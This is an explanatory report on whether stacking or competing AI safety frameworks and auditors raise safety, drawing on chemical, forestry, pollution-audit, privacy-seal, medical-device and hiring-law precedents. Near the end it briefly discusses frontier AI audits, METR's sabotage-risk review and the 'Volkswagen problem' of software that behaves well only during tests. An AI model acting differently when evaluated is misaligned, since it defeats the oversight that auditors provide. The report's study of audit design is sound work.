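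## When does following several frameworks raise safety, and when does it lower it?

A firm that faces several frameworks can follow them all or pick the easiest. Following them all can catch hazards that any one framework would miss, provided the frameworks require different checks and the firm has enough staff to do them all. Picking the easiest can make a careless firm look as safe as a careful one, and it may tempt framework writers to loosen their rules. How far they loosen them depends largely on whether buyers and regulators can tell a strict framework from a lax one.

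### Stacking inside one firm

In a hypothetical hospital, the patient-ranking software has 100 hazards, and staff working through any one framework would find 60 of them. If the hospital follows three frameworks whose checks are independent, the chance that staff miss a given hazard all three times is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so they would find about 94 hazards. If the three frameworks prescribe identical checks, staff would find the same 60 hazards three times.

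Now suppose that three sets of paperwork leave the staff less time to look for problems, so that each framework catches only 45 hazards. If the checks are independent, the hospital finds about 83, which is still more than it would find with one framework done well. If the checks are identical, it finds 45 and would have been safer with one framework.

Most real cases fall between these two. If the three frameworks use the same check for some hazards and independent checks for the rest, following all three raises safety only when the shared check covers less than about 61% of hazards.

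Each additional framework also adds less benefit. The table is based on the assumptions that the checks are independent and that each framework the hospital adds makes every framework catch 7.5 fewer hazards.

| Frameworks followed | Hazards each one catches | Hazards caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 77 |
| 3 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 85 |
| 5 | 30 | 83 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 78 |

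Different frameworks may rely on the same check. Suppose the hospital uses one accuracy report from the software's supplier to answer the testing questions in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and an insurer's questionnaire. If the supplier tested too few patients over 80, all three assessments will miss the problem. Crosswalks reduce paperwork, but they make this more likely because they also make the assessments less independent.

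The same applies to frontier developers. OpenAI answers to its own framework, the European code, the White House Accord and California's SB 53. If the company's own biology tests supply the evidence for all four, a flaw in those tests will affect all four.

Frameworks combine better when they work at different levels. In cybersecurity, a firm certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can still lack the basic protections in Cyber Essentials, so it learns something new by adding the second scheme. NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both mainly about management, so a hospital using either one would probably gain more by adding a technical test of its software than by adding the other.

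The drop from 60 to 45 is the least well-supported number in the example. Security chiefs in American finance have reported how much time compliance takes, but that time still helps safety if the paperwork leads people to check the right things. The payment card standard is a more worrying precedent, because many firms seem to have let their controls slip between annual assessments. A firm with three annual assessments might prepare for each one and let its controls slip in between, or it might maintain them all year.

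### Adding a framework that nobody checks

The American chemical industry provides better evidence of what happens when a firm adopts a framework on paper. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

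*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, which specified procedures but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. The industry association had about 180 members and had never expelled one for falling short.

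Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists thought that meetings between chief executives would shame the laggards, that new values would spread, and that firms would copy each other's good ideas. Sceptics expected dirty firms to join in order to hide among clean ones, and expected members to adopt the codes without doing the work. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to identify the bad firms, which is harder when all the firms have signed the same code and look alike.

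The results favoured the sceptics. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox compared 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for plant size and product type, and found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than the industry as a whole. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a larger dataset, covering 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to nearly four years of progress.

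Dirty firms might have been keener to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to rule this out by using facts that predict membership but shouldn't affect a plant's pollution directly, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. The method works only if those facts are linked to pollution only through membership, which is hard to prove.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. Membership cut them by about 3 a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A different method, which compared members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

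One explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Members therefore had reason to use what they learned about preventing accidents even though nobody checked. If that is right, an AI framework that nobody checks could well make a hospital's software more reliable, since the hospital suffers when it breaks down. It would do much less to prevent harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack by one of a developer's users.

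Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King, looking back in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially.

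### When one approval is enough

Adding frameworks lets more unsafe products through when a firm needs approval under only one of them. Suppose three assessors, each using a different framework, review 100 unsafe products, and each independently rejects 60. If a product has to satisfy all three, about 6 get through. If the seller can try each assessor in turn and needs only one approval, about 78 get through, because only about 22 fail all three.

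Some certifiers also keep rejections secret. A seller rejected by the most respected certifier can then move down to the next one, and buyers see only the approval it finally gets. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain that certifiers do this because sellers don't want the stigma of a public rejection.

In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a seller picks the softest certifier whose approval will still convince buyers, which isn't always the softest one available. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers.

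Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model in a simple form. A buyer's benefit from a product is

U = a + b + c

where a is the quality that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that the certifier can discover, and c is any concession by the seller, such as a cheaper licence. Buyers adopt the product if they expect U to be at least zero. The certifier approves it if U + απ is at least zero, where π is the seller's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to it. A certifier with α = 0 wants exactly what buyers want, and a higher α means a softer certifier.

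Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers are slightly doubtful about a product (a = −2), there are no concessions, and the product's hidden quality b is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10. A certifier on the buyers' side approves the product only if b is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. If the seller instead chooses a softer certifier that approves anything with b above −6, the chance of approval doubles to 80%. Buyers still accept this certifier's approval because the average b of the products it approves is 2, just enough to offset their doubts. However, half of the approved products leave buyers worse off.

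If buyers were more doubtful at the start, with a = −4, the same certifier would no longer convince them. The seller would need one that rejects everything with b below −2, and the chance of approval would fall to 60%. Firms with good reputations can therefore use soft certifiers, while firms that buyers doubt need strict ones or have to offer concessions.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly by looking at their patent rules. As the model predicts, bodies friendlier to technology owners asked them for fewer concessions, and this relationship was weaker in fields with few bodies to choose from. More mature technologies also tended to go to friendlier bodies, which fits the model too. But a buyer can find out what a patent licence costs by reading it, which is much easier than judging how safe a product is.

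The model depends on buyers knowing how lenient each certifier is. If they don't, the seller has no reason to avoid the most lenient one. Certificates then mean nothing, and buyers will trust them only if they don't realize this. *Certifying New Technologies*, which also models standards bodies, finds that a body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

The model also leaves out people who never buy the product. A company that buys an AI model for customer service has little reason to care whether the developer chose a strict test for biological weapons.

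### A strict label and an industry label

Analyses of forum shopping take the certifiers as given and examine which one a seller will choose. Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* models certifiers that choose how strict to be. A campaigning organisation and an industry association can each offer one label for environmentally friendly products. Firms differ in how much it costs them to improve, and buyers pay more for a stricter label. The campaigners want the largest total improvement, while the association wants the largest total profit.

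The campaigners face a trade-off, because a stricter standard gets more from each firm that meets it, but fewer firms meet it. When theirs is the only standard, they still choose a stricter one than the industry would. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* offers some support for this from outside the model. It compares 51 agricultural labels and finds that industry-sponsored labels had less stringent requirements and provided fewer public benefits.

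The table shows the simplest case, in which firms' costs are spread evenly over a range. The last column is each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

| | Campaigners' standard | Firms meeting it | Industry's standard | Firms meeting it | Average improvement per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' label alone | 9.0 | 15.6% | None | None | 1.40 |
| Industry label alone | None | None | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
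| Both labels | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

When the industry label arrives, the campaigners' label loses nearly half its firms to it. The industry also sets a looser standard than it would have set alone, because the firms that can improve cheaply have joined the campaigners' label, leaving it to set a standard for the rest. But about a third of all firms join the industry label that previously had no label. In this case the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

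With other assumptions, the effects of adding a second label don't cancel out. Fischer and Lyon ran simulations with different spreads of cost and different prices for green products. In one, adding the industry label cut the campaigners' label's coverage from 80% of firms to 20%, and the environment was much worse off. Competition between labels did most harm when firms had similar costs, because both labels were competing for the same firms. It also did harm when most firms could improve cheaply and only a few laggards couldn't. It helped when only a few specialists could improve cheaply, because the second label gave the other firms a standard they could meet without weakening the one for specialists. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competing labels may therefore be useful early in an industry's life and harmful later.

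In this model, adding a strict label to a market that has only an industry label always helps, while adding an industry label to a market that has only a strict one may help or hurt. Industry profits rise either way, so an industry's enthusiasm for a second framework is weak evidence of its effect on safety.

The weaker of the American generator standards could be expected to prevent more deaths than the stricter one because far more manufacturers followed it, but some of those manufacturers might have adopted the stricter one if the weaker one hadn't existed.

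Campaigners can also compete with each other. Heyes and Martin (2017), in *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, model several non-profit labels and find that a fixed number of them will compete by tightening their standards, but that the arrival of new labels pushes standards down. The market often ends up with too many labels. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, show in another model that an established organisation may narrow the subject of its label to keep rivals out, which leaves society worse off.

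Whether the set of frameworks is fixed or open to new ones seems important for AI, where new frameworks keep appearing. Creating a new framework also takes effort away from existing ones. The National Research Council's *Certifiably Sustainable?* (2010) reports that many participants in a certification workshop thought the energy going into new, competing standards would be better spent improving existing programmes.

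### When buyers can't tell the labels apart

Fischer and Lyon assume that buyers know exactly how strict each label is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, drop that assumption, so a buyer who sees a label has to work out both how good the product is and how strict the label is.

One result is the Groucho effect, named after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. If a firm with a bad reputation displays a label, buyers conclude that the label is easy to get. A label is therefore least persuasive for a firm that buyers distrust, even if the firm has improved. The distrusted firm also makes the label less credible for everyone else, which gives firms with good reputations a reason to avoid it.

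Buyers learn less from a label when they don't know its standard, even if it is the only label. In one example, where quality and the standard could each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a label with a known standard halves the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality. If buyers don't know the standard, the label reduces the error by only a third.

More labels make it harder for buyers to judge a firm's safety if they can't tell easy standards from hard ones, because they can conclude only that a labelled firm has met the easiest. If the standards' difficulty is spread at random between 0 and 1, the easiest of three will be at about 0.25 on average and the easiest of nine at 0.1. As the number of labels grows, the information in each one falls towards zero. A firm gets no credit for meeting a very demanding standard, so it may stop trying to.

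The remedies are to make labelling compulsory or to publicise one label until buyers expect every good firm to have it. Firms that can't meet any standard will oppose both, since they benefit from the confusion.

Harbaugh and colleagues say that their model suits consumers better than professional buyers, who have good reason to find out what a certificate means. Most of the customers who ask about AI frameworks are businesses, but *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) says that large business customers are themselves unsure how to measure and reduce the risks of AI. Tomei and colleagues think standardised disclosures would help, combined with pressure from insurers, auditors and investors. Until buyers have something like that, the model may fit a hospital's purchasing department nearly as well as it fits a consumer.

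### Forest certification

The longest-running contest between a strict label and an industry label is in forestry. After governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. A year later, the American Forest and Paper Association set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. Campaigners called the SFI a sham, and in 2005 they ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* describing it as greenwashing.

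The two rival schemes mostly tightened their rules, so rivalry does not always drag standards down. In 2010 they changed their rules on 27 of 48 major issues in American forestry. On 18 of the 27, the scheme that was already more prescriptive became more so, while the other stood still or moved less. The schemes never both loosened their rules on the same issue. The FSC dropped some requirements on community benefits and land tenure, which brought it closer to the SFI. In 2015 the SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, and the gap narrowed slightly.

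The FSC tightened its scheme by adding ecological rules, which cost companies money. In 2010 the SFI mostly added rules on matters such as training workers, using more of each tree and educating the public, which companies might have wanted to do anyway. An industry framework can therefore get longer and more detailed every year without requiring much that its members would resist. Counting requirements would make both schemes appear to be improving.

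This also explains why scholars have disagreed about whether the schemes converged. They could find convergence if they looked at a few prominent issues and divergence if they looked at others. Internationally, the general principles of the FSC and its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), moved somewhat closer together, although the FSC's remained more demanding on ecology.

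The looser schemes certified more land. According to figures that Fischer and Lyon cite, the FSC had certified 143 million hectares by about 2012, while the SFI and other labels under the PEFC had certified 232 million. That fits their model, though we can't know how many of the 232 million hectares would have gone to the FSC if it had been the only label.

There is less evidence about the forests themselves than about the schemes' written rules. Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts*, found that both schemes were associated with better environmental outcomes, with some limits, though well-managed forests may be more likely to seek certification. Mehta, a journalist who covered the FSC's troubles for Reuters Events, wrote that it is "hard to tell" what difference certification makes and that FSC products never sold at a higher price. If there was no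 price premium, one of the main forces in the economic models was missing, and campaigners' public comparisons of the two schemes may have done more than shoppers to keep standards up.

### Rivalry among AI frameworks

The models and the older cases suggest that rivalry between frameworks is more likely to raise standards under several conditions. The two groups of AI frameworks meet these conditions to different degrees.

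| Rivalry helps more when | Hospitals, banks and retailers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell strict frameworks from lax ones | Partly, if they ask for test results and not only a certificate | Seldom, since many tests are internal |
| Those who rely on the framework suffer if it fails | Often | Rarely, for catastrophic misuse |
| Safety costs some firms much more than others | Yes | Probably less so |
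| Firms can't drop a strict framework for a laxer one | Mostly not met | Met in part in Europe, where the law backs the code |
| Critics compare the frameworks in public | Crosswalks compare topics | Researchers compare published thresholds |

Hospitals, banks and retailers do better on the first three rows. Their costs vary a lot, so a modest framework for small clinics could bring in firms that would never attempt a demanding one, as in Fischer and Lyon's favourable case. But this group lacks a strict framework alongside the modest ones. Neither of the main frameworks has a pass mark, so a laxer rival has little to undercut. The label models imply that the most useful addition would be a demanding framework with measurable limits.

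Frontier developers look more like Fischer and Lyon's unfavourable case, in which similar firms choose between a strict label and a loose one. The European code came first, and the shorter White House Accord followed. Meta signed only the Accord, so the Accord covered a company that the stricter code did not. Safety would fall if a developer left the code and pointed to the Accord instead. European law discourages this, because the AI Act would still apply. American customers and agencies have no such rule, and they could come to ask only about the Accord.

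Anterola and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom among developers' policies. They argue that because outsiders can't easily compare or audit the policies' thresholds, a company can choose how fast to release a model while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors. If one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. Anthropic has made a similar point, describing safety as "a collective action problem".

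Two months after Anthropic dropped its cyber category, OpenAI still applied its own cyber threshold to GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's looser rule did not immediately loosen OpenAI's. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the summer of 2026. Comparing the new thresholds with those of April 2025 clause by clause, as researchers did with the two forestry schemes, would show whether the rewrite made them easier to satisfy.

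## Do competing auditors make the rules count?

Comparing the wording of two frameworks doesn't show how strictly anyone applies them. In most certification schemes, the audited firm chooses the assessor, pays the bill and can hire a different one next time. Assessors hired this way have passed polluting factories, websites that spread unwanted software, and a maker of fraudulent breast implants. Auditors in India reported much more truthfully when factories could no longer choose or pay them. Most AI assessors still work for clients who choose and pay them.

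### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times and measures air and water pollution. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings. Yet factories, auditors and officials all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000.

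The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, they changed the audit in four ways:

- they assigned the auditor at random
- they paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund
- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced
- in the second year, they paid accurate auditors more (52,500 rupees an audit for the best half, 35,000 for the worst quarter).

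The other plants hired their own auditors as before. Towards the end, the engineers secretly rechecked some of those plants too.

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of boiler chimneys exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor making up a reading had good reason to put it in that range, because a plant that just passes attracts little attention.

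Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limits was 29 percentage points higher in these auditors' reports than in the rechecks. For randomly assigned auditors, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but chance would not make the auditors' readings consistently more compliant than the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

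Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower among the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimate. Limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which is still statistically significant.

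Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money had its own effect. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. An equally honest audit would probably change less at an AI developer that faced no penalty for failing.

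Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant.

### Privacy seals on websites

The Gujarat factories had to submit an audit, but when certification is optional, assessors also have to persuade firms to apply. The firms most eager to apply may be the ones with something to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites.

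A seal gives shoppers useful information only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for each site's emails, installed its downloads and recorded any spam or spyware. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites made up 5.4% of the certified sites and 2.5% of the rest, so the seal was a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site.

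TRUSTe's seal attracted dubious sites, which had more to gain from looking safe, rather than making sites worse. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It lost money on every rejection because it charged members up to $7,999 a year.

TRUSTe disputed the findings. Replying to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Its seal concerned privacy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases, which supported the criticism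 of its checks.

A stricter competitor did not drive TRUSTe to improve. The Better Business Bureau's online privacy seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated sites in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, though that is too few sites to rule out chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and issued 631 certificates in all before closing to new members. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in January 2006.

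### Breast implants and Europe's product assessors

A much more serious failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law let makers of high-risk medical devices choose among competing assessors, called notified bodies, anywhere in the EU. Approval from any one of them let a company sell throughout the European market. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system but did not test the implants. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so employees had time to hide the industrial silicone.

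French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's top court ruled that assessors had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

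The case is weaker evidence against competition than the Gujarat experiment, because a government inspector who announced each visit and read only the paperwork might also have missed the silicone. The case does show that a certificate for a quality system can reveal very little about the product.

The EU then tightened its control of the notified bodies. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that they visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and test samples, and officials began jointly inspecting the notified bodies themselves. Several stopped certifying devices. A new regulation, which took effect for most purposes in 2021, required the rest to qualify again. To limit forum shopping, it also bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same approval, and requires a notified body to tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an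 application before the decision.

Stricter rules reduced the number of assessors while increasing demand for them, because older devices had to go through the new process too. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for many of those devices, some until the end of 2028, to prevent shortages. A country that requires AI audits before it has enough qualified auditors could face the same choice between delaying the requirement and accepting weaker audits.

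### Laboratories under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has also relied on competing laboratories since the late 1990s. A manufacturer writes down the security claims it wants tested, or adopts a standard set, and pays a government-licensed laboratory to check them. Member countries recognise one another's certificates.

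Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* that under this arrangement a manufacturer would look for the laboratory that would give its product the "easiest ride", by asking fewer questions, charging less or finishing sooner. Governments could withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but Anderson doubted that the threat would offset the commercial pressure. In 2008 he and two colleagues showed that criminals could record card details from two common British payment terminals with simple tools such as a bent paperclip. The terminals had passed a security evaluation, but the public couldn't read the reports.

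The scheme's seven assurance levels can also mislead buyers. A higher level means that the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims more thoroughly, though those claims may be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against a standard set of claims that assumed users were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but buyers could learn little from it about whether the software could withstand a determined attacker.

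In 2014 the member countries lowered the highest level at which they would normally recognise each other's certificates from 4 to 2. They could recognise higher levels for products that met requirements the countries had drafted together. Buyers had more reason to trust a foreign laboratory when it tested products against these shared requirements rather than ones the manufacturer had written.

### What AI certificates attest

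Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, resembles TÜV's work for PIP in that the assessor checks the firm's management. The assessor examines policies, risk assessments, records and interviews to see whether the firm manages its AI as the standard requires. For a hospital's patient-ranking software, the assessor would check that someone monitors wrong rankings and follows them up, but not that they are rare.

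A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It covers the competence of their auditors and the time they must spend on an audit, which limits how far certifiers can undercut each other's prices by sending fewer people for fewer days. It doesn't set a standard that the AI itself must meet. General rules for certifiers bar them from certifying a management system they recently helped to design.

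Accreditation, the official approval of certifiers, has lagged behind demand in some countries. *A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026) notes that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, two years after the standard came out. The accreditation went to BSI, which is also Britain's national standards body. Unaccredited certifiers can legally sell certificates in Britain, so a buyer has to check whether the certifier is accredited. Saxton, who advises organisations on AI governance, also warns against using the standard to score how advanced a firm is. Two certified suppliers have both met the standard, so a hospital choosing between them can't use the certificates to rank them.

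AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, comes closer to certifying behaviour. An assessor reviews a firm's controls and tests the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data, and repeats the tests at least every three months. Because the company links the certificate to insurance, it expects to lose money if certified agents cause many claims, a risk TRUSTe never faced. But it also earns more by certifying more agents, and nobody has published claims data that would show which incentive is stronger.

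Tests of behaviour go out of date faster than reviews of management. If a supplier replaces the model behind a hospital's software, last month's error rates may no longer apply, but the hospital's procedure for checking updates should still work. The hospital therefore has good reason to want both kinds of evidence.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of an AI system's results for longer than anywhere else. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

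The main measure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level in hiring. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer could still face a discrimination claim.

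In a 2024 study led from Cornell University, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and some employers say that theirs don't. The study doesn't show how many of the employers that published nothing were breaking the law. But an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, because a published audit could help a rejected applicant to sue.

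Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) found one problem in published audits from 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

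The Comptroller's review in New York was a check much like the engineers' in Gujarat, except that it exposed a lenient regulator instead of lenient auditors. Nobody has rechecked the bias calculations on a large scale, so it is hard to say whether competition made the auditors less strict. The larger question for most of the 391 employers was whether they had hired an auditor at all.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since become tougher in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more funding and staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. If the department applies that approach to hiring tools, staying silent will be riskier for employers, who can be fined up to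 $1,500 per violation per day.

Connecticut's version of the law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers some reason to test their tools, but they do not have to publish the results. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

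### Graded audits for frontier developers

Frontier developers already invite outsiders to test their models, but usually on the developers' terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under private contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they covered and whether they published. Evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

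Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would show outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves.

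| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
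| 3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits. Even a level 2 audit would not rule out deliberate deception by a developer. In an interview with Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

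The levels would help buyers tell a light audit from a thorough one. But buyers could also mistake a high level for a sign that the model is safe, the same confusion that affected the Common Criteria. A level 2 audit, for example, might establish with some confidence that a company was following a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by having auditors assess companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own promises, and by letting auditors choose the criteria.

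To limit the conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They want a non-profit body to supervise auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. The United States created a similar body for company auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues only call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In Gujarat, auditors were already supervised and could keep a client only for a limited time, but the reports were still false.

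Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They know the practical problems well, and their employers could gain if audits became compulsory.

### The case for competition among auditors

The strongest arguments for a competitive audit market are that it can add capacity and respond quickly. Brundage and colleagues think governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and they prefer not to give one institution all the power to judge AI companies. Private auditors can expand when demand rises and specialise in different risks. Europe's shortage of device assessors shows the risk of too little capacity.

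Price matters more for ordinary users of AI than for developers. A small clinic might pay for a modest audit of its patient-ranking software but go without if the only approved assessor charged it as much as a large hospital. Competition can lower the price through better tools or more efficient staff. In Gujarat, however, plants paid less for audits than a proper one cost, apparently because some auditors skipped some measurements.

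Tomei and colleagues describe a wider form of competition, in which private regulators, some of them for-profit, sell regulatory services to the firms they oversee. They draw on a proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for governments to license such regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. A regulator that was too lenient could lose its licence. Licensing would work best where officials could measure the outcome, such as a hospital's rate of dangerous rankings, and much less well for catastrophes that have never happened.

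Private firms did the audits under Gujarat's reform, and in both years more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. They still competed for a place in the scheme and for accuracy bonuses, but had no reason to please a particular factory. Electrical testing in the United States falls between the two arrangements, because manufacturers choose their laboratory but a federal agency approves and audits all the laboratories.

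The Gujarat design would need changes for frontier AI. Random assignment requires several competent auditors without conflicts of interest, and few organisations could currently examine a leading developer in depth. Developers would also have to share secrets with an auditor they hadn't chosen, possibly one that had just worked for a rival.

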